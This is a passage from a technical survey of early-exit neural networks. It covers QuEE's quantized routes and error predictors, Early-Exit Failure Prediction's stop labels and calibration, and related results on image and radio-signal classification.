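Quantization can also make deeper layers harmful. *The Rescue Effect* (Nam and Choi, 2026) studied an 8-bit version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. In the early layers, rounding error was less than 10% of the size of the useful change that a layer makes, but by layer 11 it was 52%. Nam and Choi trained a small gate at each of three exits to predict whether that exit's answer was right. Exiting early corrected a wrong answer from the full network on 9.5% of all images and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.1%. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 61.2% with 13% less computation. Part of that gain came from a better output layer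 and from training on the full-precision model's outputs, but with those held fixed, exits still added 1.2 to 1.5 points. Rounding may not be the whole cause, because Kaya and colleagues found that later layers also turn right answers into wrong ones at full precision.

Nam and Choi's gate estimates the error of the current exit only. QuEE also predicts the error of later options, so it can detect when a deep, low-precision route is likely to have a higher error than stopping.

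### Turning right and wrong answers into probabilities

To learn error probabilities, the predictors need training targets, and a single labelled image can't provide one. QuEE instead groups images for which a route gives similar outputs, and uses the error rate of the group. For one route, the procedure is:

1. Run the held-out images along the route and record each image's vector of class probabilities.
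2. Sort these vectors into K clusters with K-means. This algorithm starts from K random centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
3. Count the mistakes in each cluster. If the route is wrong on 6 of the 40 images in a cluster, the cluster's error rate is 6/40 = 0.15.
4. Run each image used to train the predictors along the route, find the cluster nearest to its output, and use that cluster's error rate as the target.

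Every route gets its own clusters, because the same class probabilities may be more trustworthy on one route than on another.

The result resembles a PCEE table, with clusters in place of confidence bins. Clusters use all the class probabilities, so they can separate images that share a confidence bin. PCEE looks up only the current exit, while QuEE builds the same kind of record for routes the image has not yet taken. The gate can't look up an output that doesn't exist yet, so QuEE needs a predictor.

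The cluster error rate is a less noisy training target than a label of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, because it already averages out much of the noise. If the true error probability is 0.15, each 0/1 label is off by 0.15 or 0.85. Training on these labels would be simpler and the predictor would learn the same average in the end, but it would have to average out the noise during training. The cluster rate also comes from held-out images, on which the backbone makes a more realistic number of mistakes than on its own training images.

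However, the targets don't capture differences between images in the same cluster. Suppose the first exit had low confidence in 10 of the 40 images above, and the route is wrong on 4 of those 10 and on 2 of the other 30. The error rates are then 0.40 and 0.07, and a gate at the first exit could tell the two groups apart by their confidence. But all 40 images have a target of 0.15, so the predictor can't learn the distinction from this cluster.

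Regol and colleagues assume that the error probability varies smoothly, so images with similar outputs on a route have similar chances of being misclassified. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this, since each image has only one label. They could test the average over many images, and did so by measuring the ECE on test images, using 1 minus the cluster's error rate as the confidence.

### The predictor and the choice of route

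Each exit has its own predictor, a two-layer network with 16 or 32 hidden units. Its inputs are the route in question and information about the image available at that exit, and a final sigmoid keeps its output between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the cluster's error rate.

The predictor therefore learns an average. For example, a group of training images may have similar features at the gate after layer 5. If, on the route 8→6→6→6, half of them end up in a cluster with an error rate of 0.05 and half in a cluster with a rate of 0.23, the best prediction for the group on this route is 0.14.

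Given the predictions, the gate picks the route with the smallest sum

λ × cost + predicted error.

This is the committed rule for several exits, with predictions in place of true probabilities. Suppose an image has reached the exit after layer 5 of the 14-layer network. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only three of the ten routes, and the errors are invented.

| Option after layer 5 | Cost | Predicted error | Sum, λ = 0.05 | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 0.5 |
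|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.318 | 0.372 | **0.480** |
| Run all other layers at 8 bits | 1.00 | 0.12 | **0.170** | 0.320 | 0.620 |
| Run all other layers at 6 bits | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.182 | **0.308** | 0.560 |

With λ = 0.2, the gate continues at 6 bits. The 8-bit route would lower the error by another 0.02, but the extra 0.16 of a full run would add 0.032 to the sum. With λ = 0.5, the gate stops because continuing at 6 bits would lower the error by 0.16 but add 0.24 for computation. The 8-bit route gives the lowest sum when λ is below 0.125, and stopping does when λ is above one third.

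The predictor is the same in every column, so a designer can raise λ in the afternoon to save power and lower it again in the evening. Confidence thresholds are just as easy to change, but they ignore what the later layers would achieve. QuEE predicts a high error on every route for a futile input, so stopping has the lowest sum.

The gate commits only to the first step of the best route. With λ = 0.2, the image runs through layers 6 and 7 at 6 bits, and the gate at the next exit predicts again using the new information from those layers. Three routes remain, because the rule against rising precision excludes any return to 8 bits. If the image is easy, the gate might predict an error of 0.06 for stopping after layer 7 and 0.04 for running to the end. The total is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.06 = 0.15 for stopping and 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.04 = 0.21 for running to the end, so the gate stops.

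### Results on four data sets

Regol and colleagues tested QuEE on image classification with these networks:

| Data set | Backbone | Exits after layers | Precisions in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | T2T-ViT-7 | 2, 4, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | T2T-ViT-7 | 2, 4, 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | T2T-ViT-14 | 5, 7, 11, 14 | 6, 8 |
| ImageNet | T2T-ViT-14 | 5, 7, 11, 14 | 6, 8 |
| ImageNet | ViT-S/14 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 6, 7, 8 |

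The last backbone was pretrained with DINOv2, which uses images without labels. Training the predictors took between 5 minutes (SVHN) and 4.5 hours (ImageNet with ViT-S/14) on one consumer graphics card.

The paper compared QuEE with a confidence threshold, PTQ4ViT at a single precision for the whole network, DQNet, and JEI-DNN. DQNet has a small controller that chooses the precision of later layers for each image, but it can't stop early. The threshold and JEI-DNN both used the backbone quantized at the highest precision.

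QuEE had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and bit operations, and its lead was clearest when bit operations were few. DQNet usually beat plain quantization, but it covered a narrow range of bit operations. A network that always runs to the end and chooses between 6 and 8 bits needs at least three quarters of the full number of bit operations, whereas stopping after layer 5 takes 36%.

JEI-DNN came a close second to QuEE and beat it in two situations. At high levels of computation, it was more accurate than QuEE and even the original backbone. Regol and colleagues attribute this to JEI-DNN training its classifiers together with its gates. QuEE's classifiers are fixed before its predictors train, so they never specialise in the images that will reach them. JEI-DNN also won on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. These are easy for a 7-layer transformer to recognise, so early exits worked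 far better there than quantization did.

On ImageNet with the DINOv2 backbone, however, quantization worked better than early exits. Regol and colleagues suggest that the backbone's middle layers are poorly suited to classification because it was trained without labels. JEI-DNN gave unstable results on this network. QuEE did best where quantization and early exits were about equally effective, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with T2T-ViT-14.

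With perfect predictions, extra options could never hurt, because the gate would not have to choose them. QuEE's loss on SVHN must therefore come from its weaker classifiers, its prediction errors, or its method of evaluating whole routes without accounting for the chance to decide again later.

The source of QuEE's lead over the other methods is less clear. JEI-DNN and the threshold rule were limited to one precision, while QuEE could use up to four. Regol and colleagues didn't test QuEE with a single precision, which would have shown how much the error predictions help on their own. As with JEI-DNN, the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

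QuEE's advantage in training effort is clearer. Regol and colleagues trained it once per network, whereas they trained JEI-DNN with 13 values of λ to draw its curve and DQNet with eight settings of its cost parameter at each target precision. Some of the retrained methods' curves jump up and down between neighbouring settings, which makes it hard to reach a particular accuracy or amount of computation.

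### How accurate the predictions have to be

On SVHN, Regol and colleagues compared QuEE networks whose predictors had different root-mean-square errors on test images. Networks with more accurate predictors performed better, and the gap widened as the networks used more computation.

The example above explains this pattern. With λ = 0.05, the 8-bit route beats the 6-bit route by 0.012, so an error of little more than 0.01 in either prediction can reverse the choice. With λ = 1, stopping beats continuing at 6 bits by 0.32, and only a very bad prediction could change that. When λ is large, most decisions depend on the amount of computation, which is known exactly, but when λ is small, the gate has to rely on small differences between predicted errors. Networks with poor predictors couldn't reach the high-computation part of the curve at all, because their gates never learned when the routes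 that use more computation were worthwhile.

The measured error is the distance between a prediction and the cluster's error rate, so it shows only how well the predictor has learned its targets. Whether the targets are any good depends mostly on the number of clusters, K. Regol and colleagues varied K on SVHN:

- With K = 1, every image has the same target for a given route, namely the route's overall error rate. Prediction is trivial, and the gate sends all images along the same route for any λ.
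- Results got worse as K rose from 1, and were worst at K = 5.
- They improved again with more clusters, and the best results came from large values of K.

Using five clusters was therefore worse than not clustering. The targets were too coarse to capture much about individual images, but they varied enough to make the predictor's task harder, and the network did better with one fixed route than when it chose routes from poor predictions.

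The ECE of the cluster error rates fell on average until K reached about 50 and then rose, presumably because each cluster by then held too few images. Regol and colleagues used 20 to 70 clusters, depending on the data set. For ImageNet they formed 40 clusters from 600 images, an average of 15 per cluster. If a cluster's true error rate is 0.15, a sample of 15 images gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.09, far larger than the differences of 0.02 that separate good routes at low λ. The predictor reduces some of this noise by averaging over many clusters, but more held-out images would probably help.

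With 20 clusters on SVHN, some clusters contained almost only images with low entropy and a high probability for the correct class, while others contained almost only uncertain images. With six clusters, the average entropy was roughly the same in every cluster, so an image's cluster gave little information about how sure the classifier was.

### The number of routes

The number of predictions a gate must make depends on how many routes remain. A network with B precisions and E exits has B + B² + … + B^E routes, or 1,364 for four precisions and five exits and 22 million for four precisions and twelve exits. Regol and colleagues call this QuEE's main limitation.

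The number of routes is less of a problem in practice than the formula suggests. Each prediction takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a backbone layer. When more than 50 routes were left, Regol and colleagues chose 50 at random, with little effect on the results. They say that excluding routes with rising precision halves the number, but the saving is much greater in deep networks. If the first segment is also fixed, the 22 million routes shrink to 1,365, and the number no longer grows exponentially with the number of exits.

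Having many routes can also distort the choice. Each predicted error is a little too high or too low, and the route with the lowest sum tends to be one whose error was predicted too low. Suppose all ten routes in the 14-layer network have a true sum of 0.30, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Stopping is only one of the ten routes, so the gate would continue nine times out of ten, with no benefit. The lowest predicted sum among the other nine would average about 0.23. The prediction errors for similar routes are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller, but it still pushes the gate towards unnecessary computation.

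Kubaty and colleagues avoid both difficulties in their own method by treating all later exits in aggregate, which requires only one prediction per exit.

### Predicting only the best next step

Regol and colleagues also tried a variant of QuEE that makes one prediction at each exit for each possible next precision, instead of one for each route. To get the training target for an image and a next precision b, they computed λ × cost + cluster error rate for every route that begins with b and took the lowest sum.

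The variant has to fix λ before training, so it loses QuEE's main advantage. Regol and colleagues tried it on one data set, where it matched the standard version at the high-compute end of the curve, with λ close to zero, but fell behind quickly as λ grew. They think the lowest sum is much harder for a small network to learn than an error probability.

The targets may also contribute to the problem. They come from the lowest sum for each training image, which is found by running every route on it, so a gate will never have that information. In the earlier three-exit example of deciding again, these lowest sums average 0.27, so the gate would continue even if exit 2 revealed nothing and stopping were better.

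The variant in effect assumes that later gates will always find the best route. This optimistic assumption does little harm when λ is close to zero and continuing is usually right anyway, which fits the pattern Regol and colleagues observed.

Standard QuEE errs in the other direction. It averages each route's error before choosing the lowest sum, so in the same example it stops at exit 1 even when exit 2 would reveal whether the input is easy. Its gates choose again at every exit, but their predictions leave out the benefit of being able to do so.

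### Bit operations and real speed

QuEE's savings are all measured in bit operations, a theoretical count. Regol and colleagues didn't time their networks. They point out that real speed depends on software written for low-precision arithmetic, which they left for later work.

The gate's decision depends on the formula used to measure computation. QuEE multiplies FLOPs by a single number of bits. Fang and colleagues use a common alternative that multiplies FLOPs by the bits of the weights and again by the bits of the intermediate results, so going from 8 to 6 bits in both reduces computation to 56% instead of 75%. Under this formula, the 6-bit route in the example uses 0.72 units of computation instead of 0.84. The gate would then choose this route for any λ between 0.125 × 0.16/0.28 ≈ 0.07 and 0.44, compared with 0.125 to 0.33 under QuEE's formula. With λ = 0.4, the gate would stop under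 QuEE's formula and continue under the alternative.

Fang and colleagues also used an RTX 5090 graphics card to time a 12-layer vision transformer that combines early exits with weights of about 4 bits. It needed 60 to 70 times fewer bit operations than the full 32-bit network, but it was only about 3.1 times as fast on CIFAR-100 (0.54 instead of 1.64 milliseconds per image) and 2.3 times as fast on ImageNet (0.71 instead of 1.61). Quantizing the full-depth network to 4 bits, without exits, reduced the time only from 1.61 to 1.28 milliseconds. Bit operations don't account for the time spent moving data, starting each operation and checking whether to exit.

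The software in that set-up packs weights of 2 to 4 bits into 4-bit containers and weights of 5 to 8 bits into 8-bit containers. All the precisions in QuEE's experiments are between 5 and 8 bits, so layers with 6-bit and 8-bit weights would probably take about the same time, and the 6-bit routes would have a higher error for no saving. Specialised chips may benefit from every bit removed, but on ordinary graphics cards most of QuEE's practical saving would have to come from its early exits. The remedy is to measure the time of each route on the actual hardware and use it as the cost, which needs no new training because the predictors don't depend on the costs.

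### Later comparisons

QuEE doesn't seem to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. Regol's CV lists it as a preprint submitted to ICML 2025, and Fang and colleagues still cited the preprint in May 2026.

Their paper includes the most direct later test of QuEE. Their own system, MAQEE, gives each layer a fixed precision that takes into account how many inputs reach it, and exits by confidence thresholds. It searches for the precisions and thresholds in turn, and retrains the network after each change to recover accuracy. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with a 12-layer vision transformer:

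| Method | Accuracy | Bit operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, 32 bits | 90.5% | 18,000 |
| McQueen, 4 bits on average | 54.6% | not reported |
| QuEE, 3 to 5 bits | 72.4% | 324 |
| MAQEE, 4 bits on average | 88.5% | 257 |

The 16-point gap is weak evidence about QuEE as Regol and colleagues designed it. Fang and colleagues reimplemented it from the paper and gave it routes with 3, 4 and 5 bits, whereas the original used 5 to 8 and dropped any precision that lowered the final accuracy too much. They note that this changes the quality of the classifiers QuEE can choose from. MAQEE also retrains the backbone's weights, which QuEE does not change.

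The same experiments suggest that, at very low precision, good quantization matters more than a good gate, because accurate error predictions can't help much if all the available routes are poor. A 4-bit network with plain confidence thresholds and ERQ, a recent post-training quantization method, reached 87.8% with 335 billion bit operations, almost the same number as QuEE.

How the designer quantizes the routes may matter too. QuEE quantizes the whole backbone once at each precision and combines the pieces. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) quantizes the path to each exit separately. It attributes part of the benefit of combining exits with quantization to this choice, which limits the buildup of rounding errors in deep layers.

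Regol and colleagues planned to add other ways of saving computation to QuEE, such as pruning (removing weights), and to train the classifiers together with the gates. They have since taken up joint training in a simpler setting, with their 2025 hinge loss for two classifiers and a gate. Joint training could recover the advantage that JEI-DNN had when using more computation, but it also puts the penalty back into training, so a designer who wants a different trade-off has to train again.

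## Predicting whether any later exit would help: Early-Exit Failure Prediction

Early-Exit Failure Prediction (EEFP), which Kubaty and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, makes a single prediction at each exit, whereas QuEE makes one for every route that an input could still take. EEFP estimates the probability that running more layers would be pointless, either because the current answer is already right or because the input is futile, meaning that every later exit would get it wrong too.

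The method grew out of a disagreement about calibration. Meronen and colleagues reported that an MSDNet whose exits account better for their own uncertainty outperforms a standard one on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Caltech-256. *On the impact of deep neural network calibration on adaptive edge offloading* (2023) found that early-exit networks that offload some images to another computer are more likely to meet accuracy and latency targets when their exits are calibrated. Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration alone can't make a network use its depth well.

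### What calibration leaves open

In the strictest sense, a perfectly calibrated exit would output the true class probabilities given the whole input. Each input has only one set of true probabilities, so all such exits would give the same output, and the network could stop at the first with no loss.

Calibration in the usual, weaker sense is a property of groups of inputs. An exit treats inputs it can't distinguish as one group, and it is calibrated if its class probabilities match how often each class occurs in each group. If exit m places input x in group Φ_m(x), its probability for class k must equal Pr(Y = k | Φ_m(x)).

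Suppose exit 1 can't distinguish between 100 photographs, of which 80 show cats and 20 show dogs. If exit 1 is calibrated, it outputs 0.8 for "cat" on all of them and is right on 80. The table gives three possible versions of exit 2.

| How exit 2 groups the photographs | Its probability for "cat" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 together | 0.8 | 80 |
| 75 cats / 5 cats and 20 dogs | 1.0 / 0.2 | 95 |
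| 50 cats / 30 cats and 20 dogs | 1.0 / 0.6 | 80 |

All three are perfectly calibrated, so an ECE of 0 does not show whether exit 2 is worth running. Exit 2 can help only if it separates photographs that exit 1 could not. The theory therefore requires each exit's groups to subdivide those of the exit before it. Kubaty and colleagues leave finding training methods that guarantee this to later work. They also concede that the groups are an abstraction, and that measuring how fine they are would be nearly impossible for high-dimensional inputs.

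In the last row, the finer grouping doesn't raise accuracy, because exit 2 still answers "cat" for every photograph. The paper's proof avoids this case by treating an exit's answer as a random draw from its class probabilities. The chance of a right answer is then the sum of the squared probabilities, which rises from 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 at exit 1 to an average of 0.76 at exit 2. Real networks return the most probable class, so finer groups may not make them more accurate.

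### The order of the scores

In a 2025 workshop paper, *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, the same group deliberately miscalibrated an MSDNet in two ways. The first was to multiply every exit's temperature by 0.3 or 3, and the factor of 0.3 produced the overconfident network that beat the calibrated one. The second was to rescale each confidence to run from 0 to 1 and raise it to the power of 10, which lowered a confidence of 0.90 to below 0.4, or to the power of 0.1, which raised it to above 0.98. The ECE became far worse, but the curves of accuracy against computation hardly changed.

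This second result follows from the researchers' use of Huang and colleagues' procedure, which gives each exit its own threshold so that a chosen share of held-out images leaves there. If a distortion keeps the images in the same order of confidence, the threshold shifts along with the confidences and the same images leave, so calibration can matter only by changing the order. It matters more for a gate that applies one fixed threshold at all exits, or for one like QuEE's that weighs the size of a predicted error against the computation required.

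Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. In an example from Kubaty and colleagues, image A has class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so A has the higher confidence. Dividing the logits by 0.3 raises A's confidence to 0.59 and B's to 0.77, because B's top class is further ahead of its nearest rival. A low temperature makes confidence depend mostly on this lead, which may be why the overconfident network did better. Overconfident versions also did slightly better when the researchers started from networks calibrated with two methods from Meronen and colleagues. One method averages over plausible weights for the last layer, and the other averages over the network's own exits.

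### Failure prediction

Failure prediction is the task of telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones without seeing the correct labels. The usual score is confidence, the largest class probability. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) objected that taking the largest probability tends to give a high score even when the answer is wrong. They instead trained a small network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With K classes, an answer must be right if this probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K.

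The correct class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the small network, ConfidNet, learns to estimate that class's probability from the classifier's last internal representation. ConfidNet does not change the classifier's answers. For a VGG-16, it raised the AUROC from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-100. The gain on the other data sets was 0.2 to 0.7 points. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up, found that making ConfidNet deeper than its original five layers did not help.

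A more direct target, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, did slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the correct class's probability gives more detail about each image, which helps when an accurate classifier makes few mistakes to learn from. The shortage of mistakes is also why they trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images. Training on a held-out set worked much worse on handwritten digits, where errors are rare. It worked slightly better on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of training images but only 66% of held-out ones. Early exits make many more mistakes than final classifiers, so a held-out set should give their error predictors enough to learn from.

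Better calibration does not necessarily make failure prediction easier. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most popular calibration methods are useless or harmful for it. A normally trained 110-layer residual network had a failure-prediction AUROC of 90.8% on CIFAR-10. Training on blends of two images (mixup) lowered it to 86.9%, and training on slightly softened labels (label smoothing) to 81.9%. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) partly disagrees, arguing that suitable calibration methods can help failure prediction on certain tasks.

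### The stop label

Early-Exit Failure Prediction (EEFP) trains the gate at each exit to continue only when a later exit would help. At exit m, the stop label is 0 if exit m is wrong and at least one later exit is right, and 1 otherwise. A gate that only predicted failure at its own exit would also send on inputs that every later exit gets wrong, wasting computation.

| Answers at exits 1, 2, 3 | Correctness labels | Stop labels |
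|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| wrong, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| wrong, wrong, right | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| right, wrong, wrong | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| right, wrong, right | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The last exit always has the label 1, because no layers remain. In the bottom row, an input that has wrongly continued past exit 1 should go on to exit 3. JEI-DNN's targets would stop it at exit 2 with a wrong answer, because they are "stop" for every gate after the best exit.

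Each exit has its own small network, called a confidence corrector, with two layers and 128 hidden units. It takes as input the five largest class probabilities at that exit. A second version also receives the outputs of the earlier exits. To train the correctors, Kubaty and colleagues freeze the backbone and classifiers, run held-out images through the whole network and compute the stop labels. The corrector's output replaces the exit's confidence in the usual threshold rule. The correctors add about 0.001% to the network's computation.

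### Scoring an exit

The stop label can also be used to evaluate any gate that uses a score. The EEFP score of an exit is the AUROC of the gate's scores at that exit against the stop labels, meaning the probability that a random input that should stop scores higher than a random input that should continue.

| Input | Exit 1 | Later exits | Stop label | Confidence | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
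| P | right | right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q | wrong | right | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| R | right | right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | wrong | wrong | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Confidence predicts failure fairly well here. It ranks the right answers, P and R, above the wrong ones, Q and S, in three of the four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. But Q is the only input that should continue, and only one of the three that should stop, P, ranks above it, so the EEFP score is 0.33. The corrector raises the score of S, the futile input, to 0.8, which lowers the ordinary AUROC to 0.50 and raises the EEFP score to 0.67.

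An AUROC gives equal weight to all possible thresholds, and the AUROC here includes inputs that would have left at earlier exits. The workshop paper therefore tried a variant, EEF1, that uses the gates' actual thresholds and counts only the inputs still in the network. EEF1 also ranked the overconfident network slightly above the calibrated one, but it separated the two less clearly.

### A formula that assumes independence

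The theory expresses the probability that the stop label is 1 as

Pr(exit m is right | x) + Π_{e=m}^{M} Pr(exit e is wrong | x),

where M is the last exit. The first term is the chance that the current answer is right, and the product is meant to be the chance that the current answer and all later ones are wrong.

Multiplying these probabilities is exact only if the exits fail independently. Suppose two exits always give the same answer and are right half the time. They are both wrong with probability 0.5, but the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second exit can never help, so the probability that the network should stop at the first is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

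Exits on the same backbone tend to fail on the same inputs. In *BEACON*, Liu, Abou-Zeid and Wu (2026) trained a network with one early exit to recognise types of radio signal. In one version, the early classifier was wrong on 46% of signals and the final one on 30%. Both were wrong on 25%, compared with the 14% expected if their errors were independent.

The correctors learn from observed stop labels, which already reflect how often the exits fail together, so they don't rely on this formula. The formula appears in a proof that the expected stop probability never falls from one exit to the next, provided that the exits are calibrated and their groups get finer with depth. The proof doesn't need independence. Whenever exits m to M are all wrong, exits m + 1 to M are all wrong too, so the chance of total failure can't shrink as fewer exits remain. Finer calibrated groups also can't lower the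 chance of a right answer.

### Results

Kubaty and colleagues compared plain confidence, confidence after temperature scaling, and the corrector's output as scores for the threshold rule. The percentages are accuracies at three levels of average computation, each given as a share of the full network's FLOPs.

| Network and data | Score | 25% | 50% | 75% | ECE | EEFP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
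| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | confidence | 71.4 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| | calibrated | 71.9 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| | corrector | 73.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | confidence | 39.7 | 71.0 | 80.2 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| | calibrated | 39.4 | 72.0 | 80.3 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| | corrector | 40.2 | 72.5 | 80.4 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | confidence | 34.0 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
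| | calibrated | 33.7 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| | corrector | 34.5 | 63.5 | 77.6 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The corrector was the most accurate in every column, but its lead over calibration was usually small. At a quarter of the computation, it led by about 1.4 points on MSDNet and 0.8 points on the two ImageNet networks. At three quarters, it led by only about 0.1 points on all three, since most images then run through much of the network whatever the gate does. On EfficientNet, the corrector and calibration had the same EEFP score even though the corrector was more accurate, so the score doesn't capture everything that affects accuracy. Results varied little between correctors with different starting weights, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 points. The experiments don't show how much the gains would vary between separately trained backbones.

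The corrector's output estimates the probability of a right answer plus the probability that the input is futile. Comparing it with accuracy leaves a gap of roughly the share of futile inputs, so the corrector's ECE of 0.15 does not by itself show poor calibration. In a test on quick line drawings, which looked very different from the network's training photographs, accuracy was about 2% and the corrector's ECE was 0.76 because it gave high stop scores to images that no exit could classify.

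The corrector's output can therefore be high either when the current answer is almost certainly right or when later exits would also get the input wrong. A system that reports its confidence to users should show the classifier's own calibrated confidence and use the corrector's output only to decide when to exit.

### The effect of the label

The corrector differs from temperature scaling in its training label, but it also has more parameters and receives more information. To separate these effects, the researchers trained the same small network on correctness labels, with 1 for a right answer at the current exit and 0 for a wrong one. They used a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet.

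| Score used by the gates | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature scaling | 48.91 | 62.98 | 65.73 |
| correctness label, five largest probabilities | 49.12 | 63.49 | 66.58 |
| stop label, largest probability only | 48.81 | 62.82 | 66.45 |
| stop label, five largest, without earlier exits | 50.82 | 63.42 | 66.23 |
| stop label, five largest, with earlier exits | 50.67 | 64.06 | 67.03 |

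At a quarter of the computation, the stop label accounted for 1.55 of the 1.76 points gained over temperature scaling. At three quarters, it accounted for 0.45 of 1.30 points, and the small network's extra information accounted for the rest. Without that extra information, when the only input was the largest probability, the stop label did no better than temperature scaling at the two lower budgets. Using two probabilities recovered most of the gain, and giving the corrector all 200 worked slightly worse than giving it five.

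Using the outputs of earlier exits added 0.6 to 0.8 points at the higher budgets but nothing at the lowest, probably because most images at that budget leave after one or two exits, so there are few earlier outputs to use.

The corrector can also be added to other early-exit methods. On Tiny ImageNet, it beat temperature scaling by 1.2 to 1.7 points at a quarter of the computation on networks trained in three other ways: balancing the training signals from the exits, reusing the predictions of earlier exits, and teaching early classifiers to imitate the last one.

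### What the stop label leaves out

Kubaty and colleagues cite JEI-DNN but did not compare EEFP with it or with QuEE, so their results show an advantage over confidence thresholds but not over gates that learn to account for computation. Differences in the label suggest where EEFP might do worse.

The stop label doesn't record how far away the helpful exit is. Suppose a network has four exits, each adding a quarter of the computation. At exit 1, input G has a 60% chance of being wrong now and right at exit 2, while input H has a 70% chance of being wrong now and right only at exit 4. Their stop probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, so a gate with a limited budget continues H before G. But continuing H uses three quarters of the network's computation for a 70% chance of correcting an error, while continuing G uses only one quarter for a 60% chance. QuEE can distinguish these cases because it makes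 a separate estimate for each later option.

The label takes computation into account only for inputs that no later exit would get right. For all other inputs, it treats any amount of further computation as worthwhile if it leads to a right answer. The label is the ideal decision when the weight λ on computation is close to zero and the gate knows whether later exits will be right. A designer can save more computation by lowering the thresholds, but that doesn't change the order in which inputs leave.

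The label also assumes that later gates will stop at the right exit. If only one middle exit classifies an image correctly, the image's stop label at exit 1 is 0, even if the gates will probably not stop at that middle exit.

EEFP also ignores cases where later layers turn a right answer wrong. With two exits, 1 minus the stop probability is the chance that only the final answer is right. The best two-exit rule subtracts the chance that only the early answer is right, but EEFP leaves this out. In the radio-signal network, the early classifier was almost completely undecided on 41% of test signals. The final classifier corrected 19% of these but turned 9% from right to wrong, so running the remaining layers raised accuracy on these signals by only 10 points, about half the gain implied by the stop label. Among signals with slightly lower uncertainty, the final classifier corrected 46% and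 turned only 0.4% from right to wrong.

The paper's equations use a single threshold for all exits, but its experiments used a separate threshold for each exit. The reported gains therefore come from better ordering of inputs within each exit. The experiments did not test whether a stop probability of 0.8 means the same thing at exit 2 as at exit 5, which would matter to a designer who wanted to use one threshold for every exit.

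### Radio signals

All of EEFP's published tests use images, but *BEACON* applies nearly the same idea to radio signals. Liu, Abou-Zeid and Wu wanted small devices to identify a signal's modulation, the way it encodes information. Their predictor's target is 1 if the early classifier is wrong and the final one is right, which for two exits is exactly 1 minus the stop label. The predictor has two hidden layers and receives all ten class probabilities from the early exit.

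The early exit came after the first, second or third of the backbone's four stages. The final classifier was right on 70.3% of signals. The last four columns give the highest accuracy within a budget of 150 million multiply-adds per signal, about 39% of what the full network uses.

| Early exit after | Early accuracy | Early errors that the final classifier corrects | Confidence threshold | Predicting correctness | Predicting agreement with final answer | *BEACON* |
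|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stage 1 | 26.3% | 63% | 43.8% | 46.9% | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| stage 2 | 53.7% | 46% | 56.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 66.2% |
| stage 3 | 67.4% | 20% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 69.8% |

The three learned scores come from identical small networks trained on different labels, so the differences between them are due to the label. At stage 2, the choice of label made a difference of about 6 points, far more than in the image experiments. Many signals in this data set are so noisy that neither classifier can identify them. A confidence rule first sends on the signals about which the early classifier is least confident, but 55% of those on which it was almost completely undecided were futile. The benefit of predicting futility thus depends on how many inputs are futile.

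Whether a later exit would help also depends on which classes are competing. The paper shows two signals with almost the same confidence, entropy and margin, both misclassified at the early exit. The two leading classes for one signal were modulation types that the deeper layers also confuse, while those for the other were types that the deeper layers can separate. *BEACON*'s predictor receives the probabilities in a fixed class order, so it can learn which confusions the deeper layers are likely to resolve. The five largest probabilities alone don't identify the classes, which may limit what EEFP's correctors can learn. A fixed order is harder to use with 200 or 1,000 classes, because most pairs of classes rarely appear in the held-out set.

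Liu, Abou-Zeid and Wu also report that the predicted chance of a correction matches the actual rate to within one percentage point. But they compared only the averages over all signals, so a predictor that output the same number for every signal could also pass that test.

### When no exit can answer

Futile errors are common in other systems that answer in stages. *EmoRouter* (2026) recognises emotions from text first, then adds audio and finally video if needed. Later stages would have corrected only 1.2% to 4.5% of the wrong answers given after text, and 7.9% to 10.3% of those given after text and audio. On every data set, using the full input would have turned more right early answers wrong than wrong ones right. These stages add data instead of layers, and the figures cover only samples that the gate chose to stop, so they don't measure how often an undecided input is futile.

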